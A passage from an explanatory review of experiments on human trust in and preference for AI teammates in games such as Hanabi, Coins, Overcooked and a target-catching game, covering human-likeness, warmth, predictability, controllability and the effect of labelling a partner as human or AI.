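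Most of the complaints were about something else. A move can look questionable because it is a mistake, because it follows a convention the person doesn't know, or because its purpose becomes clear only later. Siu and colleagues compare moves of the third kind to move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like an error but turned out to be decisive. People may admire such a move in an opponent, but they have less reason to be patient with a partner's move when they must respond to it immediately. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid moves that look bad but aren't, or explaining the reasoning to people in advance.

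Siu and colleagues write that a 1% increase in bad discards causes a nine-point drop in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. This figure extrapolates beyond the data. It is the slope of a straight line through the ratings of the seven agents other than RandomBot, and those agents' rates of bad discards ranged only from about 0% to 0.5%. If the line continued, RandomBot, which made such discards on 4.1% of its turns, would lose 37 points on a scale of about 35. With RandomBot included, the slope falls to about 2.5 points per percentage point.

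The word "causes" is also too strong. Apart from RandomBot, HolmesBot and SmartBot made the most bad discards, and the off-belief agents made some of the fewest. The line may mostly reflect other differences between these agents. Even so, SmartBot, the agent with human conventions, made this obvious mistake more often than any of the learned agents.

### A human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent

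Neither of these studies shows how the agents compare with a human partner. Attig and colleagues had 94 students play two Hanabi games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a deep reinforcement learning agent. The rule-based agent was Piers, which its designers derived from human play. The learning agent was a version of Rainbow, a general-purpose learning method.

The study's main purpose was to test two new questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well the partner coordinated during the game. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The researchers dropped a fifteenth, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, partly because people were unsure how to answer it. The nine-item Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the players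 felt like a team, and how much the partner and the participants contributed.

The average ratings were as follows:

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Feeling of being a team | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

People rated the rule-based agent much closer to the human than to the learned agent. On perceived cooperativity, it scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the learned agent and 0.2 below the human. Its overall score on the Teaming Perception Scale did not differ statistically significantly from the human's. People also found it as predictable as the human. Both averaged 3.7 on the relevant statement, compared with 2.3 for the learned agent.

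Participants thought they had contributed equally well with every partner. With the learned agent, those who judged it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (correlation −0.36). People seem to have blamed the agent when the teamwork went badly.

The learned agent had trained only with Piers, so it poorly represented agents designed to work with strangers. This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence so far that people prefer an agent built on human play. Attig and colleagues expected the learned agent to make more mistakes and lose more games with any other partner. This was useful for testing a questionnaire, because a good scale should distinguish a bad partner from a good one.

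Earlier experiments support this expectation. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* that Rainbow agents trained with a rule-based partner, or even with a mix of them, did badly when paired with copies of themselves. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) report in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that, in most cases, such agents learned to play well only with the partners they had trained with. However, training with one rule-based partner led to a much more general policy.

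It is also misleading to call the learned agent self-taught, because it learned to cooperate entirely by practising with an agent that its designers had derived from human play. The study therefore compares an agent that follows human strategies with one that learned to adapt to them, and the second was not as popular.

Another problem is that, after the two games but before the questionnaires, the researchers told participants whether each partner was a human or an artificial agent. This could have affected the ratings. Someone who had enjoyed playing with the rule-based agent might have rated it lower on learning that it was a program. Such reactions could explain all of the human partner's small advantage. They are much less likely to explain the large gap between the two agents, since participants knew that both were artificial.

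The Hanabi study also had no questionnaire about trust, but it did measure perceived cooperativity, which is related to trust. In two other studies that Attig and colleagues report, of a chatbot and a trip planner for electric cars, people who rated the system as more cooperative also tended to find it more trustworthy, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.76. In Hanabi, cooperativity ratings correlated more strongly with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84 across the three partners) than with perceived warmth (0.43 to 0.59). This fits the simple explanation that people rated the learned agent badly because it played badly. Attig and colleagues suggest linking the ratings to error rates and task performance in future work, which would help to test this explanation.

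### Learning from experts and beginners

A cleaner approach is to keep the learning method fixed and vary the human data. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) trained some reinforcement learning agents with demonstrations from people of different skill levels and others without human data. One task was Seaquest, an old video game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. In the other, a physical robot moved a loop along a wire. Participants rated how well each agent performed and how much they trusted it.

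In the online Seaquest experiment, people trusted agents trained on expert demonstrations significantly more than the other agents. Trust was also higher after long training than after short training or none. It was higher too in a "replay" condition, which seems to have reproduced the demonstrations. If so, the people who saw a replay were responding to something very close to human play rather than to what an agent had learned from it.

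Skill could explain the results for expert data, since an agent that learns from better players is likely to play better. But people also trusted videos of beginners, even though the beginners performed worse. This is the most direct sign in the four studies that something about human play, apart from success, makes people trust it. The sign is tentative, because the differences in trust weren't always statistically significant.

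In the robot experiment, data from an experienced human raised trust only under some training conditions. Performance ratings depended mainly on the training approach and were higher for replay than for short training. Trust did not always rise with these ratings, so participants weren't basing it only on how well they thought the robot had performed.

Bliek and colleagues conclude that trust depends partly on how human-like an agent's behaviour appears, and suggest that people may respond to signs of human involvement. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring how human the behaviour looked, as well as collecting ratings of performance and trust. A beginner's play might seem trustworthy because it is cautious, or because its mistakes are easy to understand. Participants might also judge a beginner by a lower standard.

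It also matters whether participants had to depend on the agents. Those in the online experiment probably only watched, since Seaquest is normally a one-player game and Bliek and colleagues refer to the beginners' play as videos. It is less clear whether participants in the robot experiment took part in the task. By Lee and See's definition, trust involves a situation where someone stands to lose something. Viewers lose nothing if a Seaquest agent fails, so the ratings may measure whether an agent seems trustworthy more than whether people would rely on it.

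### Skill, legibility or human-likeness?

Skill is the easiest explanation to check, and it fits some of the results well. In the 2025 study, the off-belief agents both scored higher with people and got better ratings than Other-Play and Any-Play. In Attig and colleagues' study, the learned agent's training probably made it a weak partner. Human-likeness isn't needed to explain why people prefer the agent that helps them more.

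The 2021 study is harder to explain this way. Three players scored far more points with Other-Play and still strongly preferred SmartBot. They might have been reacting to obvious mistakes that had little effect on the team's final score. Siu and colleagues propose giving learned agents a filter that blocks such mistakes. If people rated Other-Play with the filter as highly as SmartBot, human conventions would explain little of the original preference.

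Legibility fits the Hanabi results better than the other explanations do. An experienced player can recognise the conventions behind SmartBot's hints, and an off-belief agent's hints make sense from their literal content, so a partner has a fair chance of understanding either agent. Other-Play's hints could still carry a private meaning that players would not guess, whether or not they know the conventions. On this view, human conventions help people who already know them, but they are only one way to make an agent understandable.

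The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from asking people after the games whether they understood the agent. Their answers may partly reflect how easy the agent was to play with, just as people's ratings of a robot's predictability seemed to in the tea-making experiment by Dragan and colleagues. A better test would stop the game after a hint and ask the player what the agent meant, before anyone knew whether the next card would fit. Researchers could then see whether people trust the agents they actually understand, or just say they understand the agents they like.

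None of the three Hanabi studies included a question about how human-like the agents seemed, or reported how often the agents chose the same moves as people. The results can therefore show whether people liked particular agents built with some human input, but not whether those agents seemed human or played like humans. SmartBot could be popular and still seem mechanical, as it may have to the player who called it dumb but workable.

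Human-regularised learning could test this directly. Developers could train several agents on the same recordings and change only λ, the penalty for departing from human play. They could then choose agents that score equally well with people and make equally few obvious mistakes, but differ in how often they make the move a human would make. If people still put more trust in the agent closer to human play, and understood both agents' hints equally well, skill and legibility would be poor explanations for the difference in trust. To run this test in Hanabi, researchers would need access to a large collection of human games. The 2025 study left out human-trained agents because its researchers lacked that access.

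## Do people want a human-like partner, or a considerate and predictable one?

People may prefer an agent built on human play because it seems well-meaning, keeps out of their way, or makes mistakes that are easy to plan around, rather than because it resembles a person. A program can have these traits without acting like a human, and several researchers have varied such traits directly in agents that did not learn from recordings of people.

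### Selfish and generous agents

McKee and colleagues used Coins, a coin-collecting game that gives players a reason to be selfish. Two players, each with their own colour, walk around a small room where coins in both colours appear. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Suppose 40 coins appear, 20 in each colour. If both players take only their own colour, each finishes with 20 points. If each takes ten of each colour, each earns 20 points and loses 20, finishing with zero. Yet taking any coin within reach earns a player a point, whatever its colour. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation where people gain individually from choices that leave everyone worse off. Overcooked and Hanabi are not social dilemmas, because the partners share every point.

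The researchers trained deep reinforcement learning agents through self-play. Each agent maximised

U = r_self·cos θ + r_partner·sin θ,

where r_self and r_partner are the two players' rewards and the angle θ sets how much the agent values its partner's. At θ = 0° the agent is selfish, because U is just its own reward. At θ = 45° it is *prosocial*, and both rewards count equally. The sine and cosine of 45° are both about 0.71, so taking a partner's coin is worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71 to a prosocial agent, but 1 to a selfish one. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins and never learned to leave their partner's alone. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they did learn to avoid the wrong colour.

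For the games with people, the researchers also made one selfish and one prosocial agent clumsy. At every step, a random action had a 50% chance of replacing the one the agent had chosen. This gave them four agents, one steady and one clumsy of each type.

### Warmth and the choice to play again

Psychologists find that people quickly judge others on *warmth* (how well-meaning someone seems) and *competence* (how capable they seem). After each one-minute game, participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score.

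People noticed the differences between the agents. In the first of three studies, participants rated the prosocial agents 2.52 for warmth on average and the selfish ones 0.75, on a five-point scale that evidently started at 0. They also thought the steady agents were more competent than the clumsy ones. Clumsiness made an agent seem very slightly warmer.

The first two studies measured stated preference and the third measured partner choice. The second and third used the version of the game without losses, which added two points to every reward and so kept the dilemma. In all three, the researchers estimated the separate effects of warmth and competence:

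| Study | People | Outcome | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | Stated preference | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated preference, no losses | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 301 | Choice to play again, no losses | 2.10 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.10 means that each extra point of warmth multiplies the odds of playing again with the agent by 2.10. If someone is equally likely to play again with the agent or alone, her odds are 1 to 1. If the agent seemed one point warmer, they would be 2.10 to 1, a probability of 2.10/3.10, or about 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.69 to 2.65, corresponds to probabilities between 63% and 73%. A second point of warmth would raise the probability to about 82%. The change is smaller for someone who has nearly made up her mind. One more point would raise a 90% chance of playing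 again to 95%.

The researchers also varied the agents' motives, and in both studies of stated preference, people favoured the prosocial agents over the selfish ones. Ratings alone can't show that warmth causes the preference, but this result makes it much more likely that how an agent treated people affected whether they wanted it as a partner.

Self-interest may explain some of these preferences. Participants in the first study earned ten cents a point, and each coin an agent took from them cost them 20 cents. But ratings of warmth and competence still predicted preferences after McKee and colleagues accounted for the participant's score. In the partner-choice study, the two ratings fit participants' choices better than the score did (0.24 versus 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

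That comparison puts score at a slight disadvantage, because the screen showed only the last three coins anyone had collected and no running totals. People could see that an agent kept taking their coins, but they would have had to keep count to know how many points they had. Score might matter more in a game that displays it prominently.

### Why would anyone want a less competent partner?

In the 2024 journal version, McKee and colleagues predicted that people would prefer agents they saw as both warm and competent. But when two agents seemed equally warm, people tended to favour the one that seemed less competent.

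People preferred a clumsy selfish agent to a steady one in Coins, likely in part because a selfish partner is partly a rival and a steady one takes more of the player's coins. But this can't easily explain the whole effect, since people still tended to prefer less competent agents when the analysis included the participant's score. People may also dislike being outplayed, even when they lose nothing by it.

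The evidence does not show that people dislike competence. In the second and third studies, people who rated an agent as more competent described it slightly more positively in their own words. Competence also made no clear difference to whether people chose to play again, but in the study that measured this choice, each person had met only one agent and could not compare it with another.

The effect probably depends on the conflict of interest built into Coins. In a shared kitchen, by contrast, a skilled partner earns soup for both cooks. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues found in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that warmth and competence both predicted how receptive people were to AI teammates.

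McKee and colleagues measured preferences rather than trust, but there is evidence that warmth affects trust too. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game with 400 US residents. In the usual form of this game, one player hands over money, which grows, and the other decides how much to give back. People trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth. Seeming cold may therefore reduce trust in a program more than trust in a person. However, *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* reports that people generally consider both traits less important in AI agents than in humans, so it's unclear how much warmth matters for trust in a program.

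### Keeping out of the way

Unlike in Coins, the players in the target-catching game that Mayer and colleagues used have no conflict of interest, because both aim for the highest possible team score. The person and the agent each steer a marker around a circular field to catch targets worth up to 15 points. Crosshairs show which target each player is pursuing. The five agents were all versions of one hand-written program that planned up to three interceptions ahead. They did not use deep reinforcement learning, because learned agents would have been hard to run in the participants' web browsers.

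The analysis covered 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, first at one density of targets and then at another, with a maximum of either five or 15 on the field at once. The agents came back under new colours in the second half, so that people would judge them afresh. At each density, participants picked the agent they preferred to play with. Averaged over its four possible rivals, each agent won this share of the choices:

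| Agent | What it does | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | Ignores which target the person is pursuing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
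| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

People clearly disliked the Ignorant agent, although it scored the most points of the five agents. Some of those points would probably otherwise have gone to the person, since people scored lowest when they played with it. The team's total was about the same with Ignorant as with Omit. It was slightly higher with Ignorant when targets were scarce and slightly higher with Omit when they were plentiful, but the second difference was not significant. People could therefore have a considerate partner with little or no loss in the team's score.

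One participant preferred a considerate agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Another liked an agent that mostly stayed in a different part of the field, because the game felt less crowded.

The researchers then looked for features of the games that predicted people's choices. They report *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a model with a given effect and one without it. A factor of 1 favours neither model, and they count anything above 10 as strong evidence. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect. A large gap between the two scores made people less likely to choose an agent, with a Bayes factor of 7 when targets were scarce and 272 when they were plentiful. People seemed to mind this more when they were behind than ahead.

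It also counted against an agent if it "stole" targets, meaning that it intercepted ones the person had been first to pursue. The evidence for this was very strong when there were few targets, with a Bayes factor of about 8,000, but inconclusive when there were many. Losing a target probably matters less when many others are nearby.

The effects of unequal scores and steals are hard to separate because the Ignorant agent was worst on both. Some of the apparent dislike of inequality may just be dislike of that agent. The game also showed the person's and the agent's individual scores beside the team's total, although only the total mattered. This encouraged people to compare themselves with their partner, which is harder in Overcooked or Hanabi.

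Perceived competence had no clear effect on people's choices, even without a social dilemma. When targets were scarce, people rated the Ignorant agent just as competent as Divide and Delay, yet chose it far less often. Skill may still matter, because the same analysis included ratings of how easy and fun each agent was to play with, and a competent partner may have earned higher ratings on those.

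The choice shares and Bayes factors come from the first version of the paper (early 2025). In the abstract of their October 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues report the same main findings, that people preferred considerate agents to ones that only maximised performance, and that they appeared to dislike inequality.

### An agent slowed to human speed

Delay came closest to testing human-likeness. It kept a running average of the person's last five response times and waited about that long before choosing its next target. This was meant to stop the agent from outscoring people just by acting faster than they could.

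Delay differed from Omit only in its human-like pauses, and these made the agent less popular. Among people who had worked with both, only 23% chose Delay when there were few targets, and 35% did when there were many. If the pairs of agents were about equally common, roughly 29 people made each of these comparisons. With that many people, a split as uneven as the first would happen by chance about 1% of the time, but one like the second would happen more than 10% of the time.

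When targets were scarce, people earned more points of their own with Delay than with any other agent. That should have made Delay attractive if people mainly wanted to contribute, but its pauses may have looked like hesitation or laziness. The test is also narrow, because Delay copied the timing of human play but not how people choose targets. An agent that shared people's priorities might have done better.

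The Bottom-Feeder's priorities were plainly not human, because it went for the targets a sensible player would leave until last. When there were few targets, it was the most popular agent. But it seldom had much to choose from in those conditions and behaved almost identically to Omit, so its popularity is better evidence that people like an agent to leave their targets alone than that they like odd priorities. When there were many targets, it differed obviously from Omit because it passed up valuable targets that nobody else was pursuing, and people preferred Omit 84% of the time.

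### A partner who plays like me

The best evidence in this study that people want a human-like partner comes from one questionnaire item, "The bot and I had a similar playing style". People tended to choose the agent they rated higher on this item. The Bayes factor was about 5,300 with few targets and 28 with many. With few targets, only the statement "The bot and I were a team" had a larger weight in the model of people's choices.

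Similarity to oneself is a narrow kind of behavioural human-likeness, in which the agent is compared only with the person answering the question. A cautious player and a greedy one would give different answers about the same agent, and each might find the agent the other prefers quite alien. An agent that copied the average player could easily be unlike the person judging it.

Participants' preferences may also have influenced their ratings, because they rated both agents side by side and then immediately chose between them. This would help explain why the questionnaire ratings predicted more than 80% of choices, while scores, steals and other measurements from the game predicted only 62%.

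Researchers could check this by comparing the agents' recorded moves with people's own. If people still chose the agent whose targets and timing were closest to theirs, that would be good reason to think similarity itself matters. Mayer and colleagues did not report such a comparison. The experience with Delay suggests that matching people's timing alone would not be enough.

### Errors that people can plan around

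An agent may also be easier to work with if its behaviour is predictable. Daronnat and colleagues tested this in their missile-defence game, where people can correct the agent's aim. They built two reliable agents, which could hit about 70% of missiles without help, and two unreliable ones, which could hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent made random errors and the other tended to miss in the same direction, for example above and to the right of the missile. A fifth agent made no errors.

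Each of the 30 participants played with all five agents. The average results per 90-second round were as follows:

| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the person spent aiming | Trust rating (1 to 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable, consistent errors | 82% | 5 seconds | 7.82 |
| Reliable, random errors | 72% | 11 seconds | 6.28 |
| Unreliable, consistent errors | 60% | 24 seconds | 2.16 |
| Unreliable, random errors | 58% | 28 seconds | 2.17 |
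| No errors | 98% | 1 second | 10.61 |

Making the reliable agent's errors consistent raised trust in it by about a point and a half (p = .001). The versions with consistent and inconsistent errors were equally good on their own, but the team destroyed more missiles when the errors were consistent. A person who knows that the agent aims too high can move the crosshair down each time. Trust may have risen because the agent was predictable, because the game went better, or for both reasons.

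Predictability did not increase trust in the unreliable agents, although it made the work feel slightly less demanding. Trust ratings for these agents were already near the bottom of the scale, so random errors could not lower them much further. People also did worse with either unreliable agent than alone, when they destroyed 64% of the missiles.

The researchers deliberately gave the agents no face or voice, and missing consistently in one direction is not particularly human behavior. Their result therefore supports treating predictability as a trait separate from human-likeness.

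In pilot tests by Mayer and colleagues, an agent that switched targets whenever it found a slightly better plan seemed erratic, while one that almost never switched seemed rigid. They decided that an agent would switch only if the new plan was worth at least 20% more points. All five agents in the final experiment followed this rule, so the experiment couldn't show how much it contributed to their popularity.

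### Varied but predictable

An agent can vary its actions and still be predictable, so the finding about predictability need not conflict with the Hanabi study, in which Siu and colleagues found that agents with more varied actions tended to get better ratings. For example, a driver who stops at every red light and goes at every green one might stop at half the junctions she reaches. Her stops would be hard to predict from a list of her past stops and starts, but a passenger who could see the lights would always know whether she was about to stop.

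The list corresponds to the entropy H(A), the uncertainty about an action A when nothing else is known. The passenger's uncertainty is H(A | S), the entropy left after seeing the situation S. If the lights are red half the time, H(A) is ln 2, or about 0.69, and H(A | S) is 0. The Hanabi study measured H(A), but a partner needs a low H(A | S).

RandomBot would do badly as a considerate and predictable partner, because it picked its moves without regard to the situation. Unlike a Hanabi player, the missile-defence agents had only one job, so varying their errors didn't help the person and made them harder to correct.

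### Telling the partner what to do

People might care less about predicting a partner if they could direct it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained a deep reinforcement learning agent for Overcooked that lets people do this. During training, the agent received the usual reward r for each soup and three adjustable extras:

r′ = r + ω₁d + ω₂o + ω₃p.

Here d, o and p are 1 when the agent has just delivered a soup, put an onion in a pot or put soup on a dish, and 0 otherwise. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ were drawn at random before each training game, and the agent could see them. A delivered soup earns both cooks one point, so if ω₁ is −1, the agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a soup itself and 1 when its partner delivers one. It therefore learns to leave deliveries to its partner when it sees that weight. After training, a person can change how the agent works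 by setting the weights.

Random weights also exposed the agent to copies of itself with many different habits. In a first experiment, 59 people played with it on neutral settings, without seeing any controls. It scored higher than an ordinary self-play agent, and more people preferred it, in four of the five standard kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one of the cooks can do the three jobs, so changing the weights produced little variety in the other.

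A second experiment, with 116 people, compared three versions of the agent. In the first, participants set deliveries and onion-handling to encouraged, discouraged or neutral. In the second, they saw the settings but couldn't change them. In the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, participants rated the agent on 21-step scales. Everyone earned a bonus for each soup.

With the score held constant, people rated the controllable agent 1.4 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, slightly more than the effect of one extra soup. They also found it more predictable and more effective. At the end, they revealed their preference by choosing a partner for one last round, a choice that affected their bonus. In every kitchen, the researchers' model predicted that most people would pick the controllable agent.

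Predictability was only part of the reason. The version with visible but fixed settings seemed much more predictable than the version with hidden settings, by 1.8 steps, but not significantly more enjoyable or effective. Being able to change the settings made the agent more enjoyable than the fixed version, but it didn't seem any more predictable. People apparently wanted some control over the work as well as a partner they could anticipate.

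Participants also enjoyed an agent more when it seemed to follow its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves. An agent whose controls don't work properly could therefore be more annoying than one with no controls.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability, because an agent's behavior varies less when it has one main job. People may also have wanted to keep a job for themselves, for example by discouraging the agent from delivering soup so that they could deliver it. That motive would fit Mayer and colleagues' finding that people liked agents whose scores were closer to their own.

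### How much is left for human-likeness?

Among these results, only the ratings of playing style favour human-likeness itself, and they concern similarity to one particular human. Generosity, leaving a partner's targets alone, consistent errors and adjustable settings all made agents more popular or more trusted without making them act more like people. Some of these traits may well seem human, though, and a player could like a generous agent because they take it for a considerate person. None of the four main studies included a question about how human-like the agents seemed, so their results can't rule this out.

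Players' comments from Coins give some reason to doubt that people want a partner just because it is human-like. Players attributed very human motives to the selfish agents. One wrote, "Almost felt like he was taunting me," and another hated a character so much that they imagined downloading its code and erasing it. The prosocial agents made some players feel guilty about taking their coins. People evidently treated both kinds of agent as having intentions towards them, but wanted only the prosocial kind as a partner. Since people are both selfish and generous, an agent trained to copy them would learn some of each.

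Human data could still help make an agent considerate. Omit could leave the person's target alone because it received the location of their click from the game. An agent in a kitchen has no such information and must infer from a cook's movements whether she is heading for the onions or the dishes. It could be trained on recordings of people to predict this, and then use the prediction to keep out of her way without copying how she cooks.

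## Does it matter whether people believe their partner is human?

To find out whether believing a partner is human affects trust by itself, researchers can have everyone play with the same program. They tell some participants, chosen at random, that it is another person and tell the rest that it is an AI. If the two groups trust it to different degrees, a difference in the program's skill can't be the reason.

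This works only if participants believe the instructions and the program treats both groups alike. The second condition is easy to miss. Most programs respond to their partner, so if a label makes people play a little differently, the program will play differently too, and the difference can grow.

Comparing a program with a real person doesn't isolate the effect of believing a partner is human, because the two differ in behaviour as well as in name. Giving a human face to a partner that people have been told is an AI doesn't isolate it either, because this changes the partner's appearance but not what people know about it.

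### When people trust the machine more

*Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (Wu, Paeng and colleagues, 2016) used a game called *coin entrustment*, which measures trust and cooperation separately. Two players each start every round with ten coins. Each player gives the other between one and ten coins, then decides whether to keep or return the coins received. Returned coins double.

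Suppose Anna entrusts three coins to Ben and he entrusts five to her. If both return what they received, Anna ends the round with 7 + 6 = 13 coins and Ben with 5 + 10 = 15. If Anna keeps Ben's coins while he returns hers, she has 18 and he has 5. The number of coins a player hands over measures trust, because the partner may keep them. Whether the player returns the partner's coins measures cooperation.

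In the online experiment, 230 people played 16 rounds with a short hand-written program that the instructions called either a human or a robot. The program entrusted more coins while things went well, and usually kept its partner's coins only after the partner had kept the program's coins twice in a row. In the eighth round, it kept the coins of any partner who had always returned the program's coins.

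Both groups began by entrusting 5.0 coins on average. Just before the betrayal, participants entrusted an average of 7.2 coins to the "robot" and 6.8 to the "human", and the gap tended to widen as the game went on. The difference in entrustment over the rounds was small but statistically significant (p < .05). The two groups returned coins at nearly the same rate. In a survey, participants tended to see robots as precise and reliable, and humans as capable of feelings and sympathy.

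The "human" and "robot" differed in timing as well as label. To make the "human" believable, the researchers had the program pause before its moves, which it didn't do as the "robot". People may have trusted the "human" less partly because it hesitated, since human-like pauses made an agent less popular in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game.

In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), people worked with a teammate on chess puzzles and on the design of a truss, a framework of bars like those that support bridges. The difference was in the same direction, with people accepting the teammate's decisions more often when they believed it was an AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the same title. Labelling the teammate as an AI or a human had no significant effect on the pair's performance, but the teammate's own performance did.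 Accepting more decisions helps only if the decisions are good, so people may have accepted more bad ones along with the good.

### A new colleague on paper

People may expect an AI to be competent without expecting it to care about them. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people to imagine that they belonged to a five-member team organising an author's book tour. The team's data analyst leaves and a replacement arrives. Participants read the newcomer's profile, which described either a "data analyst" or a "data analyst AI agent" and was otherwise the same. Their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were as follows:

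| Rating | AI | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust (confidence in the colleague's ability) | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust (faith in the colleague's good intentions) | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The differences in trustworthiness and affective trust were statistically significant, but the difference in cognitive trust was not (p = .77).

Participants also chose how the team should handle two situations, such as dividing up its tasks. The researchers count these choices as trust behaviours, and the label made no significant difference to them. The average score was only 0.58 out of 4, so most people chose low-trust options whatever the label, which left little room for a difference to appear. The scores also had no significant correlation with any of the three ratings, so they may not have measured trust.

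Nobody in this study worked with the new colleague, so the ratings show what people expect from an AI before they have any experience of it. A few rounds of play might change those expectations.

### One AI among four players

A label might matter less in a group, where people have other partners to watch. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put participants in groups of three people and a simple program, which the instructions described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Like Coins, the game is a social dilemma, because a player who contributes one token gets back only 1.5/4 = 0.375 of a token, while the group as a whole gains half a token.

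The researchers expected people to contribute less in groups with a declared AI, but the estimated difference was only 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. They also ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at five tokens in either direction, and the whole interval fell within it. Ratings of trust in the group did not differ significantly either.

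This is better evidence of no effect than most studies offer, though the interval may be too narrow because the analysis accounted for each person's repeated decisions but not for the influence that people in the same group had on one another. Of the 236 participants, 44 said they had doubted whether the group was as described, but leaving them out did not change the main result.

A bigger limitation is that players saw only the group's total contribution. The program gave all its tokens every round in some groups and none in others, yet this made no significant difference to what people contributed. If players barely reacted to whether the fourth player gave everything or nothing, the game was a poor test of whether they cared if that player was human. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups where nobody can see individual contributions.

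### When disclosure reduces cooperation

With only one partner, people can see exactly how it treats them. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

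About half of the participants played with another person and the rest with S++, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes repeated defection. Within each group, some participants were told the truth about their partner and others were not. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of what the partner was from the effect of what people believed it was.

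People cooperated slightly more with the bot (46% of the time) than with other people (41%), mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. People also cooperated more with S++ than with a real human when they thought it was human, but this advantage disappeared when they knew it was a bot.

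The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third. The partner's behaviour mattered more than the label, at least early on. In the second round, whether the partner had cooperated in the first round mattered about twice as much as whether it was labelled "human" (0.98 against 0.47 in the statistical model).

Some of the later gap may come from the bot's reactions. S++ has an *aspiration level*, the payoff it expects, which falls when its partner defects. As this level falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The level fell further with people who knew they were playing a bot. A mild prejudice against bots could thus have made people cooperate less, which would have made the bot less cooperative and given people even less reason to cooperate.

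The researchers also told 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot as if it were human. These participants cooperated no more than others who knew their partner was a bot.

This experiment doesn't show that disclosure reduces trust. A player may defect because she doesn't trust the bot to cooperate, or because she has fewer qualms about taking advantage of a machine.

### Why an average of zero can mislead

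*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to human and artificial partners. In each study, the two kinds of partner had the same role and performed equally well, although their voice and appearance could differ. The artificial partners included robots, virtual characters and chatbots. Some studies only asked people to imagine the interaction.

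To compare results on different scales, the researchers divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. This gives a number called Hedges' *g*. In Georganta and Ulfert's study, for example, the difference in trustworthiness was (3.75 − 4.02)/0.60, or −0.45. A negative value means a lower result for the agent. The researchers then calculated a weighted average for each type of response, including these:

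| Response | Studies | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust that people reported | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Wanting to interact again | 6 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

Trust shown in behaviour, reported trust and the wish to interact again did not differ significantly between agents and humans. For trust shown in behaviour, the evidence against an average difference was strong, at about 13 to 1. For reported trust it was only about 3 to 1, which the researchers consider ambiguous.

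However, the average effect can be close to zero even if the effect in each study is not. If people trusted one kind of partner more in half of the studies (a true effect of 0.4) and the other kind more in the other half (−0.4), the average would be zero. With enough studies, its confidence interval would also be narrow.

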